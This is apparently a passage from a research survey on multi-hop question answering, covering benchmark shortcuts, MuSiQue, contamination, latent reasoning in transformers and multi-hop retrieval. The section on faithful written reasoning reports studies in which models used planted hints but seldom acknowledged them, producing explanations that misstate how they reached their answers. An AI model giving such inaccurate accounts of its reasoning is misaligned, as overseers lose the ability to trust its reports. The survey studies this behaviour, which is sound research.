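| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten paragraphs | 59.0 | 66.6 | 41.4 | 12.0 |
| Full Wikipedia | 34.4 | 40.7 | 17.9 | 2.6 |

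People scored 91.4 on answers and 82.6 jointly on a sample of 1,000 questions. When the network was given all of Wikipedia instead of ten paragraphs, its answer F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions, but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. A comparison question usually names both articles, while a bridge question may share few words with the second article. "Joe travelled to the office" posed the same difficulty in the milk story.

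Training with the fact labels raised the answer score only slightly, from 56.2 to 58.3. The network scored 67.0 when it was given only the marked sentences, so better selection could have helped more than the labels did.

### Answers from one paragraph

A reader could guess the answer to the Malfunkshun question from the first paragraph alone, because it already mentions a singer who died and had belonged to Mother Love Bone. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, measured how often one paragraph is enough. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, to read each of the ten paragraphs separately, propose an answer and estimate whether the paragraph contained one. The system returned the answer from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain one. It could not combine paragraphs, yet it scored an answer F1 of 67.1, when the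 best system on the public ranking had 69.8.

People also did nearly as well without the paragraph that was supposed to supply the first step. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 without that paragraph. Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions to find out why.

| What a reader needs | Example | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
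| Both paragraphs | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology; several universities appear | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | The government post of the actress who played Corliss Archer; only one actress held such a post | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, also known as the father of modern American shipbuilding | 26% |
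| One paragraph, because the question is simple | The release date of an album by Poison | 8% |

The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. Better distractors could fix only the second group. The model still scored 52.1 when each question was cut to five words, starting from "what" or "who". Comparison questions were harder to answer with shortcuts. When they clearly required both paragraphs, the model did about as well as chance.

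Min and colleagues also tried to make the distractors harder by choosing the paragraphs that their model most often mistook for the right one. The model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after training on distractors of the same kind. Much of the drop had therefore come from the distractors being unfamiliar, and questions could still be answered from one paragraph even with the new distractors.

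In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) used a model that scored each sentence separately against the question. Its top-scoring sentence contained the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random sentence. One question asks where the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. The intended chain runs from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but the sentence about the Oberoi Group shares "hotel company" and "head office" with the question, so a model can find it by matching words. The 57.2% figure somewhat overstates the problem, since a sentence can contain several possible answers and the model didn't have to choose between them.

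They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random entities from the paragraphs to each correct answer. A model that saw only the question and the ten options got 68.0% right, and a memory network that also read the paragraphs got 68.8%. Random options often have the wrong type, such as a person when the question asks for a city, which makes the answer easier to guess. Multiple choice also hid a large difference between the memory network and a network with no explicit hops. When the systems had to find the answer in the text themselves, the memory network matched it exactly for only 18.8% of questions, while the network without hops did so for 42.5%.

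### Adding documents that punish the shortcut

A model that can't chain facts may do well on these questions, but that doesn't show whether other models chain them. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, looked at 50 bridge questions and found a shortcut in 26. They then added documents that would lead a model using the shortcut to a different answer.

One question asks where the singer Sachin Warrier's former employer, Tata Consultancy Services, has its headquarters. Only the paragraph about the company mentions headquarters, so a model can find the answer, Mumbai, while ignoring Warrier. Jiang and Bansal added a copy of that paragraph in which they changed Mumbai to Delhi and replaced the company's name with the title of an unrelated article, "Valencia Street Circuit". The correct answer is still Mumbai because Warrier never worked for the invented company, but the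 model they tested switched to Delhi. They also added the real article for each borrowed title so that models couldn't spot the false documents by their odd titles.

They compared a network that reads the text once with one that focuses on different parts of the question in each of two hops and learns to predict the bridge entity. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Ordinary test | Misleading documents added | The same, after training on such documents |
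| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hop | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| One hop, fact labels | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Two hops | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two hops, fact labels | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

When the one-hop network changed from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer overlapped with an added document in 96.3% of cases. The drop in score therefore comes from the misleading content of the added documents, not just from a longer or stranger context. Fact labels hardly changed this network's score on the ordinary test but raised its score with misleading documents by more than seven points. So two models can score about the same on the ordinary test even though one relies much more on the shortcut.

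The second hop also helped, although part of the gain came from the bridge-entity labels. Without them, the two-hop network scored 43.3 on the ordinary test and 31.8 with misleading documents, still ahead of the one-hop network. Adding documents could not make a question require a second hop if one paragraph fully answered it. One such question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director, and a single paragraph names both the director and the producers.

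### Finding every fact without connecting them

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) showed in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* that a model can find every supporting fact without connecting them, so a high supporting-fact score doesn't rule out shortcuts. Suppose a question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other dates India's independence to the same year. If only one paragraph mentions the start of the Cold War and only one mentions a country's independence, a model can find both with two unrelated searches, without comparing the years.

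They called this *disconnected reasoning* and devised a test for it. Let C be the full set of paragraphs, and f₁ and f₂ the two supporting ones. The model M receives the question Q twice, each time with one supporting paragraph removed:

G₁ = M(Q, C without f₂)

G₂ = M(Q, C without f₁)

If G₁ and G₂ together contain exactly f₁ and f₂, the model found each fact while the other was absent, so it can't have used one to find the other. Yet the combined selection has an F1 of 1. Of the model's two answers, the test keeps the one with the higher model confidence. With three or more supporting facts, the test tries every way of dividing them into two groups and counts the reasoning as disconnected if any division reproduces the right output.

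Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a 2019 language model that read all ten paragraphs together. It scored 71.9 answer F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points depended on having both supporting paragraphs at once. A much simpler recurrent network scored about 60, and roughly the same number of its points came from combining facts. Most of the apparent progress from the recurrent network to XLNet came from better disconnected reasoning.

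When trained on the reduced inputs, which kept it from combining facts, XLNet still found the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7. HotpotQA's fact scores therefore show how well a model's selected facts match human labels, but they are weak evidence that it chained them.

To check the method, they ran it on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. The test attributed nearly all of that model's score to disconnected reasoning, as it should. But the test can also overstate disconnected reasoning. A model that has already learned when the Cold War began may connect the two facts properly even when one is missing from the text, and the test would count this as disconnected. Language models trained on most of Wikipedia make this problem much larger than it was in 2020.

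They addressed this by requiring models to judge whether the text is sufficient to answer the question. Each question comes in three versions, two of which lack a supporting paragraph, and a model gets credit only if it judges all three correctly. The model that finds two facts independently has trouble with this, because when one fact is missing it picks the next best match, even if the years disagree. The change reduced the answer F1 that XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7.

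### Making each step need the one before

The same researchers then built a new collection, *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), instead of repairing an old one. They began with a calculation. Suppose a model answers each step of a question correctly with probability p, and can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability r. If errors are independent, working through all k steps succeeds with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, working through both steps of a two-step question succeeds 64% of the time and the shortcut 60%. With four steps, working through every step succeeds only 41% of the time, while the shortcut stays at 60%. Longer chains therefore favour the shortcut unless r is very low.

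To keep r low, they assembled questions from simple ones in five existing collections. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, who also appears in "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" Together, these become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before joining two questions, they applied two filters:

- A trained model must fail to answer the first question without any text. Otherwise the first step requires no reading.
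- A trained model must fail on the second question with the name blanked out ("Who succeeded ___?"), even when it has ten paragraphs that include the right one. Otherwise the second step doesn't need the first.

Only 26.5% of the possible second questions passed. The researchers joined the surviving pairs into chains of two to four steps and paid workers to phrase each chain as one question. Each of the 24,814 questions comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors are supporting paragraphs for other simple questions, so a model can't recognize a supporting paragraph by its general style. No simple question, answer to a simple question, or supporting paragraph appears in both the training and test sets.

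The next table compares the result with those on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, a 2020 collection of questions generated with hand-written rules. All figures are F1 scores, with about 20,000 training questions from each collection.

| Measure | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, answers | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph, answers | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
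| Disconnected reasoning, answers | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Disconnected reasoning, supporting paragraphs | 93.0 | 98.5 | 63.4 |
| Model without the question, supporting paragraphs | 67.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, a model could find nearly all the supporting paragraphs without seeing the question. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced the dataset, had cited lower single-hop scores than on HotpotQA as evidence that many of its questions require several hops. Those scores were accurate but did not reveal this shortcut.

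The filters lowered the one-paragraph model's score on MuSiQue from 59.2 to 32.0. Separating the training and test questions had an even larger effect. With an ordinary random split, the same model scored 85.1, and a model given no question scored 69.5.

A model that split each question into simple ones and answered them in order scored 57.9 on questions with two steps, 47.9 with three and 28.1 with four, a decline similar to the calculated one. A model that read everything at once scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps. This steady score suggests that it often answered the last step directly, though questions with more steps may also differ in other ways.

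Each question also has an unanswerable version, made by removing the answer to one step from the text. When models had to tell the two versions apart, the one-paragraph model's test score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, and the best full model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

### What the filters miss

The filters remove only the shortcuts that particular models could find in 2021. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filtering with models trained on the finished collection, about a fifth of the second steps failed the filters. That is a far smaller share than in the original pool, but a stronger model could find more shortcuts. Questions joined in this way can also sound unnatural. One asks when Napoleon occupied the city where Marie Antoinette's mother died, without naming either woman. People scored lower on MuSiQue than on the other collections, so a model's shortfall from 100 partly reflects unclear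 questions and disputed answers.

Another weakness is that the labels mark whole paragraphs, while each step needs a particular fact. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) tested small classifiers that predict whether the retrieved passages contain the fact for each step. They did clearly better than a baseline that used the number of labelled paragraphs retrieved. That number is therefore only a rough guide to whether the system has the facts it needs.

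### Current scores and remembered answers

Scores on MuSiQue still vary among current models. *Toryx Stratum* (2026) reports an exact-match comparison of eleven models on October 5, 2026. The five best were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3. The other six scored between 31.3% and 49.7%. These figures aren't comparable with the F1 scores of 2021, because exact match gives no credit for a correct answer that is worded differently.

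A system can also retrieve every supporting fact and still have its answer marked wrong. *PRISM* (2025) examined 181 MuSiQue questions on which a language-model system's answer didn't match the reference. In about 53% of them, the system had retrieved all the labelled evidence but either failed to combine the facts or phrased the answer differently. Longer chains are still difficult. In *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a method that keeps track of confirmed facts outperformed other methods by more on harder questions.

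High scores are harder to interpret because a language model may have seen the answers during training. *F1 is Not Enough!* (2020) notes that HotpotQA's training and development questions are online with their answers, while the test answers are hidden. Many researchers evaluate on the development questions because they can score their systems without submitting them. *Track, Rank, Crack* has the same number of MuSiQue questions at each chain length as MuSiQue's public development set.

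Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, asked models the questions without the text, much as Kaushik and Lipton had done with bAbI. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for four of the nine models they tested.

| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 41 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33 | 39 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 37 | 13 |
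| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 26 | 9 |

With the text, GPT-4o got 69% on HotpotQA. Up to three fifths of its correct answers might therefore not have depended on the text. MuSiQue is less affected, but its first filter was meant to exclude questions whose first step a model can answer unaided. The models used for that filter stored much less knowledge than GPT-4o, so many of the questions no longer meet this condition. The difference in knowledge is probably larger for models released since then.

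Fang and colleagues call this leakage, but a model can answer correctly without the text for several reasons. It may have memorized the question with its answer, it may know the two facts from Wikipedia and combine them, or it may guess, which is easy when the answer is yes or no. Only memorizing the question and answer is strictly contamination, and combining known facts may even involve chaining. All three make the score a poor measure of how well a model selects facts from the text it receives.

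Their other tests give mixed evidence that models rely on memorized wording. When they rephrased 2WikiMultihopQA questions without changing the meaning, Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50%, but Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80%, which memorization can't explain. They also altered HotpotQA questions so that the original answer should no longer be right. Claude 3 Haiku still gave that answer 40% of the time, GPT-4o 18% and DeepSeek-V3 13%.

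Finally, they changed the evidence, for example by replacing "Dubai" with "Mars", so that a model had to follow the text even when it contradicted what the model had learned in training. Scores fell for most models, by as much as 30% for DeepSeek-V3 on HotpotQA. They had chosen the changes that conflicted most with what a model had learned, and random replacements lowered scores less. Some of the drop may therefore come from models disregarding implausible passages rather than failing to find the facts.

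Newer tests are designed to keep models from answering from memory. For *RECON* (2026), three language models first attempted all 1,604 candidate questions without any documents, and a filter flagged those that at least two models answered correctly. This filter catches only what those three models know. *REALHOP* (2026) rebuilds 790 MuSiQue questions around newly coined names, so no model can have read the answers. It also adds sentences with similar but wrong relations, as Jiang and Bansal did with whole documents. Human reviewers checked 100 of these questions and found errors in the supporting chains of only two, both caused by a pronoun that referred to the wrong person or thing.

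## Fact selection inside transformers and language models (2017–2026)

Using invented names keeps a language model from answering from its training data, but doesn't show how it finds facts in the text it receives. Current language models use the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. It looks up earlier text with almost the same operation that the end-to-end memory network used to look up statements.

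### From hops to layers

A transformer keeps a vector for every token of its input and updates all these vectors in each layer. It predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. When the input ends with a question, this vector does the job of the memory network's query u. If x is the vector at the last position and xᵢ the vector at position i, one *attention head* computes

q = W_Q x, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

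pᵢ = softmax(q·kᵢ / √d)

x′ = x + W_O Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

The four W matrices come from training, and d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Nearly everything else has a counterpart in the network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues.

| End-to-end memory network | Transformer |
| --- | --- |
| Slot for each statement | Position of each token |
| Query u | Vector x at the last position, which the head turns into a *query* q |
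| Input vector mᵢ | *Key* kᵢ |
| Output vector cᵢ | *Value* vᵢ |
| u + o | x plus what the head has read (the *residual* connection) |
| Hop | Layer |
| Answer matrix W | Matrix that scores every token as the next one |

The biggest difference is that a transformer's stored entries also update one another. The memory network computes mᵢ and cᵢ from the words and position of statement i alone. In a transformer, every position makes its own lookup in every layer. The vector for "milk" in "Joe left the milk" can incorporate "Joe" in one layer and "office", from the previous statement, in another. It may then contain the milk's location before the question arrives, so a question that took the memory network two hops might need only one more lookup. A transformer could also add "the hallway is west of the den" to the vectors for "The den is east of the hallway", which the 2014 network could not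 do.

In most language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. When a question follows a story, the story's vectors therefore can't depend on the question, and the model, like the entity network, has to process the story before the question.

A transformer can also look up several things at once, because each layer has many heads. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so it produces 5,120 sets of attention weights at the last position, compared with the three that the end-to-end memory network usually produced.

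Finally, each layer contains a *feed-forward* network, which processes every position separately and adds its output to the vector there. These networks supply knowledge from training that is not in the text. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured their contribution on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which come with no story. They checked which parts of a layer added an update that pointed most strongly to the token the model then produced. In Llama 2 13B, they found such an update from a feed-forward network for 68.5% of the correctly answered prompts, and from attention for 28.8%. The figures for Llama 3 8B were 17.6% and 9.7%, so this method leaves much of that model's computation unexplained.

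### bAbI facts in book-length text

A transformer can in principle do everything the memory networks did, but general-purpose language models had trouble with the same stories. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) scatters the sentences of bAbI stories through text from English-language books. It adds book sentences as filler, in their original order, until the text reaches a chosen length, from the story alone to 10 million tokens in total. The filler never affects the answer, so any loss of accuracy comes from difficulty finding and using the facts.

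They tested 34 language models and counted a score above 85% as satisfactory.

| Supporting facts | Facts in the story | Median accuracy without filler | How long accuracy stayed satisfactory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 2 to 10 | 99% | Up to 4,000 tokens for most models, 64,000 for the best |
| Two | 2 to 68 | 64% | Two models, and only without filler |
| Three | 4 to 320 | 38% | No model, even without filler |

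Models had much of this difficulty even without filler. The median score fell by 61 points between one-fact and three-fact questions, although the stories with three supporting facts also contain far more irrelevant ones. Adding filler lowered scores further. Kuratov and colleagues estimated that popular models effectively used only 10% to 20% of the text they could accept.

These models had seen a few examples in the prompt but had not been trained on the tasks. Much smaller models that were trained on the tasks did better. A recurrent memory transformer with 137 million parameters, trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, still answered one-fact questions well at 10 million tokens, and a variant reached 50 million. The tasks are therefore solvable at these lengths, though bAbI's small vocabulary helps trained models more than others. Kuratov and colleagues point out that a trained model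 can quickly learn which words separate a planted fact from the text of a novel.

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 550 BABILong questions from ten tasks, with texts of 64,000 to 1 million tokens. Given the whole text at once, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 67.1% correctly and GPT 5.6 Sol 70.7%. When the models searched the text with standard commands and read short extracts, they scored 92.0% and 94.0%. With this method, GPT 5.6 Sol processed only about 4,000 new tokens per question.

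The lower pair of scores probably understates how well the models can handle long texts. The full-text runs used about 130,000 tokens per question, but an even spread over the five lengths would average at least 250,000, and Opus 4.5 can't accept more than 200,000. Some of the longest texts may therefore have been cut off, removing the facts near their ends. In a simpler test by Belcak and colleagues, which plants a single sentence in documents of up to 500,000 tokens, GPT 5.6 Sol always found the sentence with search but only 80% of the time with the full text. A model this strong is unlikely to miss a fifth of such sentences if it receives them all, so some of these documents may have been cut off too.

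Opus 4.5 also wrote more when it searched, about 900 tokens per question compared with fewer than 100 when it had the full text. Longer output can't fully explain the gain from searching, because GPT 5.6 Sol gained almost as much while writing about 550 tokens in both conditions. Still, writing more before answering can make a large difference when a model has to chain facts.

### Silent and written chains

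To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify the performer, John Lennon (the bridge entity), and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. It can do both steps within the layers that produce the first token of the answer, which researchers call *latent reasoning*. It can also write "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before answering, which is called *chain of thought*.

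Writing down "John Lennon" makes the name part of the text, so the model can use it again from the first layer onwards. The 2014 memory network similarly added the text of the first selected fact to the question. In a silent chain, the model represents John Lennon only as part of a vector, like the sum u + o in the end-to-end network, and only the remaining layers can use it. A model can also combine the two methods. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model able to make two silent hops per written step could reason twice as deep in the same number of written steps.

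Writing out reasoning steps seems to help models combine facts more than recall them. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) compared Qwen-3 models with and without a long written chain of thought. They did about equally well on the separate sub-questions, but the written chain significantly improved answers to the full questions.

Findings from questions whose facts are in the prompt may not apply to questions whose facts are in the model's weights. In the milk story, all the facts are in the prompt, where attention can access them. The facts about Lennon are in the weights, spread over layers that the computation passes through in a fixed order.

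### Two hops through the weights

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked separately for evidence of each reasoning step that a model takes without writing it out. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", and Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

For the first hop, they took the model's vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured how strongly it pointed to the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They repeated this with "Thriller", which should score lower if the model identifies the singer. For the second hop, they shifted the vector slightly in the direction that raised the score for Stevie Wonder and checked whether the completion became more similar to that of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

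| Evidence for | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hop | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 61% | 50% |

These figures are for the best layer of each model. In the smallest model, both hops appeared together in at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. Results varied widely by question type. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 52 types passed a stricter threshold of 64% for both hops, which corresponds to 80% for each.

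The tests count any change in a score in the right direction, however small, and don't require a correct answer. They are evidence that a two-hop path exists in these models, but not that it usually determines the output. The larger model improved only at the first hop, which Yang and colleagues suggested may be why earlier researchers had found larger models getting better at single facts faster than at combining them.

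Biran and colleagues studied questions that a model answered incorrectly even though it could complete both halves, such as "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is". They had first removed questions the model could answer from a fragment, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

To find out what a vector represents, researchers inserted it into a different prompt that asks for a description, and read what the model wrote. They recovered the bridge entity at the end of the phrase describing it, such as "the performer of Imagine" for John Lennon, in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its answer was right. The final answer appeared later, at the last position. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it didn't.

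Their explanation is that the second hop can come too late. If a model stores the fact about Lennon's wife in layer 10 but identifies Lennon only in layer 12, the computation has already passed the layer that stores this fact. A memory network with layer-wise sharing would not have this problem, because every hop uses the same embeddings.

Biran and colleagues tested the idea by *back-patching*. They took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier one at the same position and ran the computation through the layers in between again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. However, they counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. The result shows that the earlier layers often hold what is needed to answer correctly, but back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions because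 nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

### New facts, old facts and facts in the prompt

Models can sometimes answer multi-hop questions about famous people without using the bridge entity, and even careful filtering may not remove this weakness. For example, "John Lennon", "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" may have appeared on the same page many times in a model's training text, so the model can go from the song to the singer's wife without first identifying Lennon. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

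Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", each in 30 wordings. For 450 such chains, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, to teach the models to chain facts. They tested the models on two-hop questions about 243 other chains.

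The models learned the single facts almost perfectly and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance, and they assigned the correct city about the same probability as a random one.

This experiment also tested the idea that the second hop comes too late. If facts were scattered over the layers at random, about half the chains would be in a usable order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training only the first layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only later layers on the second ones. Accuracy stayed at chance. Training a middle layer to represent the bridge entity didn't help either. So for newly taught facts, something other than the order of the layers must prevent the model from chaining them.

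Changing where the facts came from made a large difference.

| Source of the two facts | Answers without written steps |
| --- | --- |
| Both new, taught in separate documents | At chance |
| Both new, taught in the same document | Above chance |
| Both new, given in the prompt among ten other chains | Above chance |
| One new, one from the model's original training | About 20% correct |

The last row used 17 sets of facts that linked invented people to real things, such as a favorite programming language. Answering a question might then require the year in which that language appeared. No document could have connected the invented person to the year, so correct answers are good evidence that the models silently chained the two facts. The models had learned nearly all the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. If chaining always worked, they would have answered roughly 64% of the questions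 correctly, so they seem to have chained the facts successfully about a third of the time.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity has to serve as both an output and an input. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay, while "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to Hay, and the two vectors for Hay may not match. Adjacent sharing was one solution to a similar problem in the end-to-end memory network, because the vector that one hop reads is also the vector that the next hop matches against. The hypothesis doesn't explain why one old fact is enough to make the chain work, and Balesni and colleagues leave that question open.

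Newer models are generally better at chaining facts without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested this with questions about real-world facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, which was better than the later Opus 4.5.

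Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee success either. *Physics of Language Models* used what may be the simplest possible test. Each prompt contained three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about a birth year. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch for the study on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat that figure, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the advantage they had. Llama 3 8B, which did better than chance in the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, is the same size but had much more training, so silent chaining may appear only late in training.

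### Tracing a story question by intervention

These experiments do not show how a model that answers correctly finds the facts it needs in a story. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this process from start to finish in Llama 3 70B for one kind of question. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds. If neither can see the other, Carla knows that her own container holds coffee, but the correct answer for what she believes Bob's holds is "unknown".

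Prakash and colleagues ran the model on two stories and copied the vector at the last position from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. The first story could be the one above, where the answer to the question about Carla's container is "coffee". In the second, Carla would come first and the drinks would be new, so the answer to the same question would be "tea".

When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the vector already contained the answer. Between layers 34 and 52 it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The vector at this stage therefore can't contain the word "tea" and must contain something like "the first drink", which gives the correct answer in the second story but Bob's beer in the first.

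Similar swaps at other positions gave the rest of the path.

| Layers | What the swaps locate |
| --- | --- |
| 20–34 | The vectors of each character and container hold their place in the story, first or second |
| 33–38 | The vector of each drink holds the places of its character and container, along with its own |
| 34–52 | The last position holds the place of the correct drink |
| 52–56 | The last position looks up the drink at that place |
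| After 56 | The last position holds the drink's name |

Prakash and colleagues call each lookup a *lookback*. The model stores a reference next to the information it may need and later uses a copy of that reference to find it, much as a key and a value share a slot in a key-value memory network. The first lookup goes from the character and container to a position in the story, and the second goes from that position to a drink. The link between the two hops is therefore a position rather than a bridge entity such as Joe.

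A third lookup appears when the story says that Carla can observe Bob. Replacing that sentence's vectors changes the answer only up to layer 23, and replacing those of the question and answer changes it only after layer 31. Between those layers, changing the answer requires replacing both sets. A lookup should produce this pattern, because a new reference works only if the copy it must match changes too.

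The swaps show that the second lookup depends on the first. Changing the result of the first lookup sends the second to a different drink, as the proposed mechanism predicts. A table of attention weights for the same story might show the last position attending to "coffee" with a weight near 1, but it would not show why the model attended to that word rather than "beer", or whether an earlier lookup affected it.

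Each experiment used only 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the result doesn't explain the model's failures. Because the stories have only two characters, it is hard to tell exactly what the third lookup retrieves. But Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in two other models and in a separate collection of belief stories. It is less clear whether models are as orderly when they chain facts stored in their weights without writing out the steps, and *Layer-Order Inversion* questions the assumption that successive hops occur in successive layers.

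### Whether written reasoning names the facts behind an answer

Tracing requires access to a model's vectors and a lot of work on each kind of question. A written chain of thought is much easier to inspect, and it often lists the supporting facts in the order of the inference. But the model generates this text too, and it can produce a sensible explanation for an answer that it reached in some other way.

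To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, the model must have used it, and the reasoning should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study, of QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models. The findings are compatible, since a model can be more faithful than others and still omit most hints. The second study used only one type of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

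Hints are unusual facts, though, because they let a model answer without working through the question, and a good explanation would not normally cite them. It should cite a supporting fact such as "Joe left the milk", so models may well name supporting facts more often than hints.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the task requires it, and that models otherwise often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The models clearly needed the written step for the invented facts about Russ and Hay, since they performed at chance until they wrote down the bridge entity. Gemini 3 Pro can answer 60% of two-hop questions without written reasoning, so the same step may be optional for it, and a reader can't tell from the text whether the step was needed.

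Even when the supporting facts are labelled, a model can cite them but get its answer from memory, other evidence or surface cues. *REALHOP* describes these three ways of bypassing the labelled chain.

One remedy is to check the written claims by experiment. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors a chain of thought presents as decisive and compares the new answer with the one the reasoning implies. Suppose a model explains that the milk is in the office because Joe was there when he left it. Replacing "office" with "garden" in the statement about his journey should change the answer to "garden". If the answer stays the same, the explanation was wrong about that fact. If it changes, the model used the statement, but it may have just picked the last room mentioned before "Joe left the milk". Adding "Fred went to the kitchen" between the two statements would test this, because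 only a model that picks the nearest room would then answer "kitchen".

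## Retrieving evidence step by step from large memories (2020–2026)

A story can fit in a prompt, but the five million article openings that a system has to search in HotpotQA's full-Wikipedia setting cannot. For collections this large, researchers returned to the procedure of the 2014 memory network, which selects a statement, adds its text to the question and scores the memory again. Each slot now holds a paragraph, and a language model produces the vectors.

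### Searching again with the retrieved passage

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, introduced a system of this kind. (They are a different group from the one behind DMN+.) "Dense" means that the system compares learned vectors instead of counting shared words. A language model called RoBERTa turns every passage p into a vector h(p) in advance. At hop t, the same model reads the question q joined to the passages retrieved so far and produces a query vector qₜ:

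qₜ = g(q, p₁, …, pₜ₋₁)

P(pₜ | q, p₁, …, pₜ₋₁) = exp(h(pₜ)·qₜ) / Σₚ exp(h(p)·qₜ)

The sum in the second line covers the whole collection, and the probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its passages. With two hops, the model makes the same two selections as the 2014 network. But RoBERTa encodes the question and the first passage together, so the passage can change how the question's words affect the score, which wasn't possible with the 2014 network's linear score. Every hop also searches the entire collection, so the second passage doesn't have to pass the filter on the question's words that key-value networks used.

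Xiong and colleagues trained the system on HotpotQA's labelled passages. They paired each query with the right passage and many wrong ones, including some that shared words with the question and some that belonged to other questions. Once training had settled, they froze a copy of the passage encoder and stored its vectors from many training batches as further wrong choices. Freezing the encoder kept these vectors from going out of date.

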